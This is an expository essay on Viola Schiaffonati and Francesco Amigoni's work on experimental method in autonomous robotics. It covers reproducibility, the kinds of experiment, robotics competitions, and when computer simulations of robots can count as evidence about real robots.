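# Viola Schiaffonati and Francesco Amigoni on Models, Simulation and Experiments in Robotics

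## Why robots have to be tested by experiment

Viola Schiaffonati, a philosopher of science and technology, and Francesco Amigoni, a roboticist, work at the Politecnico di Milano in Italy and write about how engineers test autonomous robots. An autonomous robot, such as one that searches a damaged building for survivors, senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts without continuous human supervision. Since 2009 they have published together, often with other colleagues, on what makes a good experiment in robotics and what a simulation can contribute to one. Their central question is what justifies claims about how such a robot will behave, especially in a place where nobody has tried it yet.

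Programmers can prove how some computer programs will behave without running them. For example, they can show that a sorting routine never needs more than a certain number of steps for any list of a given length. Such proofs are seldom possible for the programs that steer robots, so engineers run the robot and observe what it does. Schiaffonati and Amigoni ask what engineers may conclude from these observations.

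### Machines that surprise their makers

Schiaffonati and Amigoni start from the idea that a robot is a technical artifact, a term from the philosophy of technology for a physical object that people design and make to fulfil a function, with a plan for its use. This changes the purpose of a test. A physicist who gets an odd value for the charge of an electron may blame the apparatus or the theory, but not the electron, because it has no function to fulfil. A robot does have a function, so whoever tests it compares what it did with what its designers wanted it to do. Halting in front of a half-open door may be exactly right for a hospital delivery robot with instructions to wait for staff, but it is a failure for a rescue robot. A tester therefore needs a statement of the function and the conditions of use before any measurement can count for or against the robot.

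The makers of a robot have to experiment on it, even though they designed it and wrote its code, because they cannot fully predict what it will do. Amigoni and Schiaffonati, in *Explorative Experiments in Autonomous Robotics* (2016), give two reasons for this. The first is the robot's complexity, since its sensors, motors and software modules interact in ways that even the designers can hardly predict. The second is the environment, including the people in it, which the designers did not build and do not fully know. In a 2022 article of the same title, Schiaffonati describes a group of mobile robots that enter a building after a gas leak, communicate with one another, explore the damaged rooms and report a map to the rescue team. Nobody can know beforehand which doors have jammed or where the debris lies.

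Of the two, the environment seems the harder problem. In *Using Competitions and Simulations for Robotics Experiments*, a set of undated workshop slides, Amigoni says that good models of robots exist because robots are artifacts and "we (should!) know how they work". But wheels slip, surfaces reflect light, and people do unexpected things. Better engineering can make a robot easier to analyze, but it helps much less with an unknown building, because much of the point of autonomy is to send robots where people can hardly go.

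### Principles taken from physics

If roboticists have to experiment, they can look at how older sciences do it. In *An insightful comparison between experiments in mobile robotics and in science* (2009), Amigoni and Schiaffonati, with Monica Reggiani of the University of Padua, compared 17 robotics papers published between 1991 and 2008 with principles from natural science, particularly physics. The papers were about localization, which means working out where a robot is on a map, and mapping, which means building the map from what the robot senses as it moves.

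Schiaffonati and Amigoni define an experiment as a controlled experience, meaning a set of observations and actions in a controlled context that bears on a hypothesis. Looking at a drop of water through a microscope is only observation, but coloring the drop first with a reagent to bring out the microorganisms can make it an experiment.

Under the principle of comparison, researchers should know what others in the field have already done and, more narrowly, document their experiments thoroughly enough that later researchers can compare results. Following the computer scientist David Johnson, Amigoni and colleagues say the best way to compare a new algorithm with an old one is to run the old code, the next best is to write a new version from the published description, and the worst is to copy the numbers from the earlier paper. Most of the comparative mapping experiments they read seemed to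 rely on a new version, which leaves the reader unsure whether the old algorithm did worse because it is worse or because it was reimplemented badly. They also ask researchers to be honest about anomalies. Astronomers, for example, found Neptune because they took seriously the gap between the calculated orbit of Uranus and the observed one.

People often confuse reproducibility with repeatability. A result is reproducible if other experimenters can get it by starting from the same initial conditions and using the same type of instruments and the same techniques. It is repeatable if it comes out again over a number of trials, at different times and in different places, so that luck cannot explain it. Suppose a robot maps office floors. Its makers run it thirty times, on different days and in several buildings, and each map is off by about ten centimeters, so the result is repeatable. A second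 laboratory then buys the same robot and laser scanner, follows the published description and gets maps that are off by half a meter. Other laboratories cannot reproduce the original result because the makers had tuned a threshold in the software and never mentioned it.

In the papers they read, Amigoni and colleagues saw more progress on reproducibility than on repeatability. Some researchers had begun to share code and data, and a few, including Grisetti, Stachniss and Burgard in 2007, had studied which parameters affected the outcome. Repeatability was harder to achieve because runs with physical robots take time and the hardware breaks. Amigoni and colleagues use cold fusion as a warning about failing on both counts. In 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told the press that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop, but they gave too little detail for others to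 reproduce the experiment and no adequate evidence that the effect came from systematic trials.

The remaining principle, justification or explanation, requires researchers to collect and interpret data, and to draw only conclusions that the data support. For robots, this mostly means testing in varied environments. A team that tests in one building can tune its parameters to that building without noticing. Most of the 17 papers dealt with a single environment, often a university.

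The three authors describe what they call a paradox. To score a map, a tester compares it with ground truth, an independent and more accurate record such as hand measurements or satellite positioning. But where ground truth exists, somebody has already solved the mapping problem, and users want robots for places where nobody has. This is a sharp case of the ordinary worry about induction that the buildings in the test may not resemble the buildings that come later. Testing can still be useful, and one paper in their sample suggests a partial way round the paradox. Newman, Leonard and colleagues (2002) let a robot explore, had it return to where it began, and measured how far from the starting point it ended up. This test requires only a mark on the floor, not a survey of the building. It also measures whether the map is good for finding the way, which is what a robot needs a map for.

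The analogy with physics is imperfect. Physicists experiment to confirm or refute theories, while roboticists mostly want to know whether a system works, and Amigoni and colleagues concede that in robotics "it is not clear what plays the role of theory". When they looked at actual practice, they found that the 17 papers together covered all the principles but had almost none in common, because each team attended to the aspects that suited its needs.

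### Five things that researchers call an experiment

Part of the difficulty is that computing researchers use the word "experiment" in different ways. The computer scientist Matti Tedre described five uses in *The Science of Computing* (2015), without trying to prescribe how the word should be used. Amigoni and Schiaffonati applied his categories to 11 papers that had won awards for cognitive robotics at ICRA and IROS, two large robotics conferences, between 2010 and 2015.

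A feasibility experiment shows whether it is possible to build a system that does a task. Tenorth and colleagues (2012), for example, showed that their language for exchanging knowledge between robots could encode the information a mobile robot needs to pick things up and put them elsewhere. A trial experiment measures chosen variables, usually in a laboratory. Thobbi, Gu and Sheng (2011), whose robot helps a person move a table, ran ten trials to see how quickly its learning algorithm settled on the best policy. A field experiment takes such measurements outside the laboratory, in the messier settings where people will use the system. In his slides, Amigoni suggests the DARPA Robotics Challenge as an example, a contest run by the US military's research agency in which robots attempted disaster-response tasks such as opening valves.

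In a comparison experiment, researchers test rival solutions against each other on stated measures. Thobbi and colleagues did this too when they recorded how both ends of the table moved, first with the robot predicting the person's motion and then with it only reacting. In a controlled experiment, researchers also state a hypothesis, fix or vary the relevant factors by design, and remove whatever might confound the result, so that they can generalize from it. Amigoni and Schiaffonati found it hard to identify robotics experiments that fully fit this description. In a controlled experiment with the table-moving robot, the team might predict that anticipation will make the table jolt less, fix the weight of the table and the height of the lift, recruit a good number of people, give each of them both versions of the robot in random order, and test the difference statistically.

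Tedre's five kinds of experiment support different claims. One successful demonstration proves that a robot can do a task, but not how often, where, or whether a simpler machine would have done as well. The list does not rank the five kinds, however. A buyer of rescue robots may learn more from a rough field experiment in rubble than from a carefully controlled one in an empty room. The problem arises when readers treat a feasibility experiment as a prediction of how the robot will perform.

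### Eleven years of conference papers

Amigoni and Schiaffonati, with Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo, then surveyed 95 papers from the robotics sessions of AAMAS, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, between 2002 and 2012. The survey is a chapter of *Methods and Experimental Techniques in Computer Engineering* (2014), which Amigoni and Schiaffonati edited. The most common topics were planning (32 papers) and the coordination of several robots (21). For each paper, the three checked whether the researchers had implemented and run a system, and whether they had used simulated or physical robots. They also looked for public data or code and for comparisons, separating comparisons with the researchers' own variants from those with other people's systems. They noted what the researchers measured, in how many settings, and whether they reported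 anything beyond averages.

Most of the papers presented experiments, including all 35 from 2010 to 2012. The survey plots the use of simulated and physical robots by year without giving overall percentages, but simulation clearly dominated, and the share of papers with physical robots stayed roughly constant. Teams commonly ran extensive experiments in simulation and added a simpler demonstration on a real robot. The share of papers that compared the new system with any other was not very large, although over the years more of those comparisons involved systems from other research groups. Sixteen papers linked to additional material, such as videos, code or data, and the links in 11 of them still worked in April 2012. Only 5 of 81 papers (presumably all those with experiments) reported cases in which the proposed approach failed or had a low success rate.

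That last figure may be the most damaging. In the 2009 paper, Amigoni and colleagues had pointed out that anomalies mark the boundary of the domain in which a conclusion holds. If authors leave out the failures, readers can't tell from the paper where a robot stops being reliable.

The researchers surveyed may not be typical, because AAMAS sits between robotics and research on software agents, and the counts stop at 2012. The coding was also generous. When a paper presented several systems and its authors compared only one of them with an outside rival, the whole paper counted as making that comparison. This rule makes comparisons look more common than they were, so the shortage of them is more believable. Amigoni, Schiaffonati and Verdicchio were still optimistic, chiefly because researchers were moving to standard simulators and commercially available robots, which let others rerun an experiment.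 But the most popular simulators, Webots and the family that grew up around the RoboCup soccer and rescue contests, appeared in only six papers each, and the most popular robots, the Pioneer series, in only eight.

### The model inside the robot

Amigoni and Schiaffonati's chapter "Models and Experiments in Robotics", in the *Springer Handbook of Model-Based Science* (2017), surveys how researchers assess by experiment the computational models embedded in robots. The word "model" needs some care here. The map that a robot builds of an office is a model inside a robot. It represents the office, and the robot uses it to choose a path. A program that imitates the robot as it drives around the office is a model of a robot. It represents the machine together with its surroundings, and researchers use it to learn about the machine. An error in the map may send the robot into a wall, whereas an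 error in the imitation misleads the researchers and leaves the physical robot's behavior as it was. (The handbook's next chapter, by Edoardo Datteri, concerns yet another relation, in which the robot itself serves as a model of a living system.)

According to Amigoni and Schiaffonati, embedded models are hard to assess mainly because the interactions between robots and their environments are difficult to estimate and model accurately, especially when no human supervises the robot continuously. In mapping, for example, a tester can rarely test the mapping module on its own. The map depends on the module, the scanner, the route and the building, so a tester cannot tell from a bad map alone which of them was at fault.

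The chapter reports that roboticists have responded by borrowing from traditional experimental practice and by using simulation (running a model of how a system changes over time), benchmarks, standards and competitions. A benchmark fixes a task and a measure so that different groups can score their systems in the same way. A standard gives such arrangements institutional backing. The chapter's citations include test methods for emergency-response robots from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a paper on standardization at the international bodies ISO and IEC, and a 2014 article, co-written by Amigoni, on the draft standards of two working groups. Industrial robotics already had some standards for evaluating factory systems when researchers in autonomous robotics were still debating whether they wanted any. One likely reason is that a factory can arrange the environment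 around the robot, which removes much of the unpredictability that a standard test would otherwise have to represent.

It is less clear whether competitions count as experiments. Like experiments, they have precisely defined settings and explicit measures. But Amigoni also notes that a competition usually scores a whole robot, while an experiment isolates one or a few abilities, and that competitions are hard to repeat under the same conditions. He therefore asks which of Tedre's kinds of experiment each competition resembles, and adds that the result is not a ranking.

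| Competition | Task | Scoring | Closest kind, according to Amigoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCup Middle Size League | Two robot teams play soccer | Criteria defined only for the purposes of the game | Feasibility, partly trial |
| Humanitarian Robotics and Automation Technology Challenge | Autonomous landmine detection | Mines correctly detected, area swept | Between trial and field |
| euRathlon | Mock emergencies on land, at sea and in the air | Measurements mixed with judges' opinions | Moving from trial to field |
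| DARPA Robotics Challenge | Disaster response | Thresholds for task completion, and time | Field |
| RoCKIn@Home | Domestic service | Yes-or-no achievements for tasks, quantitative measures for single functions | Comparison |

RoboCup organizers can rebuild the pitch exactly, but not the opposing team, the light or the noise, and nobody can tell from a 3–1 win whether the winners had better vision or better wheels. To help distinguish such causes, RoCKIn, an EU-funded project, scored functions such as object recognition and localization separately from the household tasks that depend on them. If a robot fails to fetch a cup, these scores give its makers some idea of whether it failed to recognize the cup or lost track of its own position. Even so, Amigoni classifies RoCKIn as a comparison experiment and none of the five competitions as a controlled experiment.

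## What a simulation of a robot is, and when it serves as an experiment

A simulator comes much closer to giving full control over the conditions than any of the five competitions did. The light in a simulated arena changes only if a researcher changes it, and the same two teams can meet a thousand times from the same starting positions. Researchers can therefore do something in software that closely resembles the controlled experiments Amigoni and Schiaffonati rarely found in robotics papers, but whether it is a controlled experiment depends on what a simulation is.

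### A model that somebody runs

Amigoni, Reggiani and Schiaffonati, in *Simulations Used as Experiments in Autonomous Mobile Robotics*, define a simulation as a model plus its execution. The model represents a part of reality, and the execution makes the model change over time as that part of reality would. They build on the philosopher Stephan Hartmann, who in *The World as a Process* (1996) defined a simulation as the imitation of one process by another, where a process is a system whose state changes over time. Hartmann distinguished static models, which describe a system at rest, from dynamic models, which include assumptions about how it evolves. A hospital floor plan is a static model. Adding rules for how a delivery robot moves around the hospital makes it dynamic, and it becomes a simulation when somebody runs it.

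Amigoni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a scale model of a bridge. If an engineer builds it to show buyers the final shape, the material does not matter, and the model only needs to stand on a table. If she wants to know how the construction materials will hold up in the weather, she has to expose the model to wind and rain, and the environment then executes the model.

In most simulations, a computer makes the model change over time, as the weather does with the bridge. A fully specified computational model is a program, a stored sequence of operations, and the simulation is the process of running it. Typically the program takes the state of the system at one moment, calculates the state a moment later, and repeats. A sorting routine also changes the computer's memory step by step, but running it is not a simulation because it does not represent the behavior of any system over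 time.

The definition includes physical models that work without a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* gives the example of a working hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay, which the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to study possible changes to the bay. Hartmann called such cases "experimental simulations" and reserved the word "simulation" for those based on theoretical models. The philosopher R. I. G. Hughes objected that Hartmann's definition was too narrow because it left out simulations that imitate a system's structure rather than its dynamics. This objection matters little here because engineers who simulate a robot want to know what it will do.

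### Fifty centimeters, more or less

A simulation of a mobile robot has to represent how the robot moves, what it senses and how it is controlled. Control is the easiest part to represent because it is already software, a program that chooses the next action based on the history of perceptions and actions. A team can often run the same code in the simulator and on the robot. The simulation also has to represent the robot's interaction with its environment, which is much harder.

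Amigoni and colleagues give the example of a robot told to "go forward 50 cm". A real wheeled robot may travel a little more or less than that, because its wheels slip, the ground is rough or the motors are inexact. Simulators usually work out the effects of actions with a physics engine, which is software that calculates how solid objects push, slide and collide. For perception, they add random errors to the sensor data. USARSim, one of the most popular simulators when Amigoni and colleagues were writing, took its physics from the engine of the shooting game Unreal Tournament 2004. They liked this because competition between game companies had led to very good models of colliding objects.

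Here is an example, with invented numbers, of what can still go wrong. Suppose that a robot receives the command 25 times in a row, for a total of 12.5 meters, and never corrects its position. The simulator gives each move an independent random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 cm. Because independent errors partly cancel, the standard deviation of the total error grows with the square root of the number of moves, reaching 2 × √25 = 10 cm after 25 moves. Now suppose that the physical robot's wheels also slip, making every move 1 cm too short, and that the model doesn't include this slip. The physical robot will stop 25 cm short on average, an error that is missing from the simulation.

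Running the simulation more times does not remove this error. Ten thousand runs would pin down the average simulated distance to within about a millimeter, but that average would still be 25 cm too long. The error also grows with distance. After 100 moves, the random spread has only doubled, to 20 cm, while the drift has reached a meter.

Researchers seem to simulate most where they trust their models of how a robot interacts with its environment. Amigoni and colleagues note that people who design walking robots rely heavily on simulation, probably because they have good models of how a leg behaves on a given terrain. Researchers in robot vision use it less, probably because they lack good models of how cameras behave under changing light and shadow. Mobile robots fall somewhere in between, which may be why their builders adopted simulation late.

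### Flight training and protein folding

According to Amigoni and colleagues, researchers can use a simulation as an experiment, but a simulation is not an experiment in itself. A student pilot in a flight simulator is running a simulation but not doing an experiment. A biologist who simulates protein folding to study a gene is using the simulation as part of an experiment. In his slides, Amigoni explains that simulations and experiments are both controlled, but an experiment also needs a purpose, such as confirming or refuting a theory, and an interpretation of the results.

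The protein example is weaker support than it looks, because the simulation in it assists a larger experiment. Amigoni and Schiaffonati (2010) observed in *Good experimental methodologies and simulation in autonomous mobile robotics* that roboticists increasingly simulate instead of experimenting with real robots. Hartmann lists supporting an experiment and substituting for one as separate functions of simulation, alongside exploring a system's dynamics, developing hypotheses and teaching. The phrase "used as an experiment" covers both functions, but only a simulation that substitutes for an experiment has to supply the evidence alone.

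Philosophers differ on how closely simulation is related to experiment. Amigoni and colleagues mention Naylor's *Computer Simulation Techniques* (1966), which treats simulation as a technique for conducting experiments on a digital computer. They credit Hartmann with the view that simulations replace experiments that are impossible in reality. This fits galaxies better than robots, because a team can usually test the physical robot, though slowly and at some expense. They also cite John Simpson for the view that simulations are a special kind of experiment. But Simpson's *Simulations are not Models* (2006) describes simulation as inferring future states, which sounds more like calculation.

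The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes two easily confused claims. The first is that computer simulations are literally experiments. The second is that if they were experiments, that would be a good reason, or even the only reason, to believe their results. In *Are computer simulations experiments?*, the philosopher Beisbart (2017) argues against both.

Beisbart starts from three conditions: an experimenter intervenes on a system, observes it, and does both mainly to learn how it reacts. A potter meets the first two, since she shapes the clay and watches it, but she normally does so to make a pot. If she wants to find out how a new sort of clay behaves, she may be experimenting. The third condition also explains why the student pilot isn't experimenting, since the student wants to learn to fly rather than to find out how the simulated aircraft reacts.

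If a simulation is an experiment, it must be an experiment on something, and Beisbart considers two candidates. The philosopher Wendy Parker holds that a simulation study is an experiment on a programmed computer, but Beisbart replies that researchers do not generally observe the hardware and may never find out which machine on a network ran the job. The other candidate is the target system, which researchers run the simulation to learn about. But nobody touches or observes the physical robot during a simulation, and it may not exist yet.

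He adds what he calls the over-control argument. In the 1880s Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The design of their apparatus did not settle what they would find. Anyone simulating their experiment would have to decide, at least implicitly, whether the earth moves relative to the ether, and the output would follow from that assumption. A simulation can still surprise people, because nobody can work out in their head everything that follows from a complicated program. For example, twenty simulated robots may jam a doorway that each could pass through alone. But a simulation cannot by itself refute the assumptions built into it. The slipping wheels are an example, and adding random errors does not change this, because the researcher chose their distribution.

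Beisbart admits that this argument is more open to objections than his others, since it may be hard to say exactly which assumptions are necessary to run an experiment. Robotics adds a complication, because a team may run the robot's own control program in the simulator. If the program crashes after an hour, the team has learned something about a real artifact that it will later install in the robot. The run can therefore be an experiment on the software without being an experiment on the robot in a collapsed building. Beisbart's position allows for this, because he denies only that every simulation includes an experiment.

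Beisbart proposes that simulations can model possible experiments, and that many do. Setting the starting conditions takes the place of intervening, and reading the output takes the place of observing. This is close to what Amigoni and colleagues mean by using a simulation as an experiment, and it makes clearer that such a use depends on how faithful the model is. If a paper reports a 95 percent success rate in simulation, a reader who thinks that simulations are experiments may accept the figure as a finding about the robot. On Beisbart's view, the figure is a consequence of the model, and somebody still has to show that the model is faithful enough for the purpose. He imagines a mathematical genius who carries out a simulation's calculations in her head within milliseconds. Her answers would be as useful as the computer's, but nobody would say that she had done an experiment.

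That seems the better way to read robotics papers, whichever word their authors prefer. Physical experiments, like simulations, often use stand-ins for their target, as the earlier version of the encyclopedia entry points out. Mendel grew peas to learn about heredity in general. Similarly, engineers who test a rescue robot in an arena full of rubble still have to argue that the results apply to a collapsed building. Unlike a simulation, though, the arena has real friction whether or not anybody thought to include it.

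The 2026 entry describes a newer proposal, by the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, that avoids the choice between model and experiment. Alvarado defines a computer simulation as a complex technical artifact and treats it as a scientific instrument. The entry cites a 2013 paper by Schiaffonati and Verdicchio in connection with this idea, which suits Schiaffonati's work with Amigoni because that work begins by treating the robot itself as an artifact. On this view, a simulator that misrepresents the robot is still a simulator but needs calibration, like a thermometer that reads two degrees too high.

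### Recordings of real robots

Public data sets are harder to classify under the definition. The repository RADISH and the European project Rawseeds offer sensor recordings, such as laser scans and measurements of wheel rotation, from real robots moving through real places. Other teams run their own mapping programs on these recordings. Amigoni and colleagues say one could describe this as a simulation with an unusually precise model, since the recording replaces the robot's interaction with the world, or as a real experiment in which one team collects the data and another processes them later, somewhere else. They conclude that there is a continuum from full simulation to real-world experiments, with data sets in between.

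But a recording cannot show what a robot would have sensed if it had made a different choice. If the robot that made the recording turned left at the end of a corridor and the program under test would turn right, the data set has no scans of what lies to the right, so the test stops there. Amigoni warns in his slides that data sets are "Not useful for closed-loop systems!", meaning systems whose actions affect what they sense next. A recording can test a program that builds a map from whatever data arrive, but not one that decides where to explore, and such decisions are much of what makes a robot autonomous.

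On the other hand, a recording contains facts that nobody assumed. If the wheels slipped by 1 cm on every move, the wheel measurements will disagree with the laser scans, and a mapping program that ignores slip may draw the corridor too long. The single continuum therefore leaves out a trade-off. A data set can contradict the researcher's assumptions, as a real experiment can, but it allows less intervention than even a crude simulation, in which the researcher can make the robot turn right.

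Rawseeds turns recordings into benchmarks for tasks that do not involve choosing actions. A benchmark problem consists of an unambiguous description of a task, raw data from several sensors, and a method for scoring the results. A benchmark solution adds a detailed description of an algorithm, its complete output on those data, and its scores. A later team can then check the algorithm's scores against its output.

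### What simulation makes easier

Amigoni and colleagues group the advantages of simulation by the experimental principles they had taken from physics. Simulation makes comparison easier because two systems can face exactly the same conditions. To compare two programs that plan a path around obstacles, a researcher has to keep the shape, size and position of every obstacle the same, which is far easier in software than with real furniture. A standard simulator also measures quantities such as computing time, memory use and accuracy in the same way on each run. The three hope that common tools will encourage researchers to share their code, so that others can run the original program instead of reconstructing it. Teams in simulated contests also use the same simulator. In RoboCup's rescue simulation league, for example, they compete in large simulated disasters built with USARSim.

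They expect simulation to help most with reproducibility and repeatability, because simulated batteries never need charging and simulated hardware need not break. USARSim came with about a dozen ready-made maps, and a team can easily move its robot from an office to a crowded street or a parking lot. This is useful, but repeating an experiment in a simulator is a weaker test than repeating a physical one. Researchers repeat physical experiments at other times and places so that conditions they haven't noticed will vary, and in a simulator only the conditions somebody has programmed can vary. A second laboratory that gets the same result from the same simulator confirms that the first reported its work correctly, but a mistake in the simulator's model of the wheels, for example, would affect both results.

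Simulation helps with justification mainly by making it easy to change the setting and by providing ground truth. A simulator already holds the exact position of every wall, so a researcher can compare the robot's map with the true one without surveying anything. Three of the 17 papers that Amigoni and colleagues reviewed in 2009 had used simulated data with added random errors, which the reviewers consider a partial solution to the shortage of ground truth. Simulation also avoids their paradox that ground truth exists only where somebody has already mapped the building. But the simulated building is one that the researchers or their suppliers designed. A map of it that is accurate to 3 cm shows that the mapping program can handle the errors that somebody thought to include.

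The three authors acknowledge that they leave open how far anyone can trust results from simulations, and whether such results carry over to other settings and other robots. Amigoni's "pragmatic answer" in his slides is that people believe a simulated experiment in a published paper because the reviewers found it convincing. He wants a better answer, which must involve checking simulators against physical robots.

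They also ask whether it is reasonable to simulate a real robot with a small robot in a small environment. By their own definition this would be a simulation, with reality executing the model as the weather does for the bridge. Beisbart regards work with a physical model as a real experiment on that model, unlike work with a computer program. The small robot's wheels really do slip, even if its makers didn't consider slipping, but it is uncertain whether they slip as the large robot's wheels would. A half-size robot made of the same materials has about an eighth of the weight and a quarter of the surface area, so its wheels press less hard on each square centimeter of floor. Its sensor errors may not shrink with it. A laser scanner with an error of 2 cm, for example, is twice as inaccurate relative to a half-size corridor.

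## What a simulation can show about a real robot

Amigoni and colleagues left open how far simulated results can be trusted. Schiaffonati returned to the question without Amigoni, working with Edoardo Datteri, a philosopher at the University of Milano-Bicocca. They published their account in 2019 and revised part of it in 2023. They divide a simulation into layers, which makes it easier to say what must be right before a simulated robot can be used to learn about a real one.

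### From the robot to the computer

An engineer describes the target system, which may be an existing robot or only a plan, with a theoretical model that lists its parts and the regularities that govern them. Datteri and Schiaffonati argue in *Robotic Simulations, Simulations of Robots* (*Minds and Machines*, 2019) that a computer simulates this model and not the robot directly. One rescue robot can have many simulations, because one engineer may describe it as a moving point with a mass and another as a body with four driven wheels and a laser scanner. Their minimum condition for simulation is that the simulating system's parameters depend on one another in the way the model states.

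In 2023 they added a layer, the simulation model, which is the program that the computer runs. It differs from the theoretical model because much of a robot is not software. Engineers describe an electric motor by a continuous relation between electrical and mechanical energy, which a program can only approximate in steps. The controller is a partial exception, since it is software on the real robot too. The program also contains parts that don't belong to the robot, including a model of the environment and what the philosopher Juan Durán calls integration modules, which synchronize the program's parts and pass data between them. An engineer who is satisfied with a simulated arm therefore still has to translate the program back into a theoretical model before building the arm, because the code doesn't specify which motor to buy.

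A program can implement a correct theoretical model badly. Suppose the equation dv/dt = (u − v)/τ correctly describes how a motor's speed v approaches its commanded speed u, with τ equal to 0.1 seconds. A simple program advances in steps of length Δt, and each step multiplies the remaining gap between v and u by 1 − Δt/τ. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the gap shrinks by a tenth each time, much as it would in the motor. With steps of 0.25 seconds, the factor is −1.5, so the simulated speed swings above and below u by a growing amount.

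### Radio tags, a swarm and a corridor

Datteri and Schiaffonati distinguish two uses of a simulation. In a prediction-oriented use, the researcher uses the simulator in place of the target system and takes its behavior as what the target would do. In a model-oriented use, the researcher compares the simulator's behavior with the target's to find out whether the theoretical model could correctly explain how the target works.

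Their clearest model-oriented case comes from biology and uses a robot as the simulator. Grasso and colleagues (2000) wanted to know whether lobsters find food just by steering toward the side where the smell is stronger. They built a small underwater robot, RoboLobster, that steered this way. It almost always reached the source of the smell from 50 cm away but almost always missed it from a meter. Since lobsters do much better, the researchers rejected the mechanism as too simple.

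The tag-dropping rescue robots are a prediction-oriented case. A team from the University of Freiburg won the 2006 RoboCup contest for virtual rescue robots with simulated robots that dropped radio tags as they explored. Each robot recorded the tags on its map, and any robot that later detected one could correct its estimate of its position and align its map with the others. The simulated team located itself and mapped the buildings fairly well. The simulated robots closely resembled a physical robot, Zerg, but Datteri and Schiaffonati found no report of a physical team that dropped tags. The simulated sensors had the same parameters as the real ones, except for the range at which they could read and write tags, which seems a large exception because the method depends on detecting tags.

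Cheah, Hou and Slotine (2009) tested a way to keep a group of robots inside a moving region, such as a circle or a ring, while each robot communicates only with its neighbors. They simulated 100 robots, each a point with a mass of 1 kg, that had to stay at least 30 cm apart. The simulated swarm had no physical counterpart, and Datteri and Schiaffonati count the simulation as predicting the behavior of fictional entities. Such a prediction seems hard to prove wrong without building the robots.

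In the Steel study, by contrast, a physical robot was available. A team from the University of Pittsburgh had written an algorithm, Steel, for coordinating rescue robots with some human help. Volunteers used the same interface to guide a simulated and a physical robot down a narrow corridor littered with paper and lava rocks. Completion times, pauses, changes of heading and numbers of commands were similar for both robots. The 2019 article treats the comparison as model-oriented because it tests whether the simulator contains a good theoretical model of the robot. The evidence is weaker for a robot without a human helper, because people correct small errors as they steer, which can hide differences between the simulated and physical robots.

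### Robots that nobody has built

Engineers often simulate a robot because they haven't built it yet. In 2019 Datteri and Schiaffonati classed this as prediction-oriented, because nobody can compare a simulation with a robot that doesn't exist yet. In 2023 they classed it as model-oriented, arguing that engineers can compare the simulator's output with design specifications instead of with a measured robot. For example, if a client wants a robot vacuum cleaner that is quick and cheap, engineers translate this into specifications such as the time allowed for cleaning a given area. Comparing the output with the specifications tests whether a particular design can produce the desired behavior.

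Schiaffonati and Amigoni's example is a control method for humanoid robots that Oussama Khatib and colleagues tested in simulation in 2004. The simulated robot had to hold its left hand still while it swung its left elbow. One controller was "dynamically consistent", meaning that the forces that move the elbow do not accelerate the hand. It performed the task better than a controller without this property. They call the result a conditional prediction: if this design controlled the robot, the robot would behave this way in these conditions. A forecast that it will rain tomorrow, by contrast, is unconditional.

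Conditional predictions only partly reconcile the two papers. The 2019 article already treated every simulation result as conditional, a description of what the target would do if the theoretical model were correct. Both uses therefore start from a conditional prediction and differ in what the engineer does next. She may compare the result with a specification and choose a design. Or she may assert that the robot in the workshop matches the model and predict, without the condition, what that robot will do. The Freiburg team's runs could serve either purpose, so on this reading the papers differ mostly in their labels.

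When RoboLobster lost the trail, the researchers learned that a description of lobsters was wrong. But if a simulated humanoid misses its specification, they learn only that the design is not what the client wanted, not that the description of the robot was false. The 2023 meaning of "model-oriented" thus covers testing both whether a model is true and whether a design is suitable. However, comparing a simulation with a specification cannot reveal a bad simulator, because the specification contains no measurements of a physical robot.

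### Four premises

Suppose that a simulated delivery robot crosses a crowded lobby without touching anyone in 990 runs out of 1,000. Before concluding that a physical robot will do about as well, an engineer needs four premises, all of which appear in the 2023 account:

- The theoretical model is adequate. The robot's brakes, for example, work as the model states.
- The program implements that model faithfully, without errors such as the overlong time steps in the motor example.
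- The supporting software does not itself change the robot's behavior.
- The environment model is accurate where it matters for the task, including how people walk.

If the physical robot bumps into visitors, at least one premise is false, but the engineer can't tell which from the collision alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, who pointed out that a hypothesis can't be tested without auxiliary assumptions. The brakes may be worse than those in the model, the simulator may have delivered camera images without the delay of a real network, or visitors may walk faster than the simulated ones. A failure in simulation is just as ambiguous, and an engineer may reject a good design because of a fault in the simulated floor.

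Engineers can narrow the search by testing the premises separately. They can halve the time step to see whether the result changes, run the same model on another physics engine, or measure the real robot's braking distance in an empty hall. Each check makes its own assumptions, but those assumptions are often easier to defend than the whole simulation.

Success is ambiguous too, because errors can cancel out. For example, simulated brakes that are too good may make up for simulated visitors who are too careless. Even if all four premises hold for the planned robot, the simulation shows only that the design can do the task if the workshop builds the robot as modeled. Other designs might do equally well, which matters to a biologist who wants to know how lobsters actually find food, but much less to an engineer, who needs only one design that works.

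### Early checks on simulators

Roboticists were checking simulators against robots long before this account appeared. Gat (1995), in *Towards principled experimental study of autonomous mobile robots*, used statistics to analyze reproducible experiments on real robots and found that a modular simulation accurately predicted a real robot's behavior. Gat used simulators as models, not as surrogates for experiments. The times and distances Gat measured followed exponential rather than normal distributions, so a simulator should not be validated by averages alone. In an exponential distribution, about 5 percent of runs take more than three times the average (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). A simulator could get the average right and still miss the long runs in which a robot wanders until its battery dies.

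Researchers also ran many accuracy tests on USARSim, the simulator used in the Freiburg and Pittsburgh studies. *Bridging the gap between simulation and reality* presents quantitative results on its accuracy and explains how to move code between simulated and real robots. Other researchers validated its laser scanner, the information that robots extract from its artificial video, and the performance of its robot platforms. These tests mostly support the premise that the theoretical model is adequate, but they provide less evidence about rubble that nobody has modeled.

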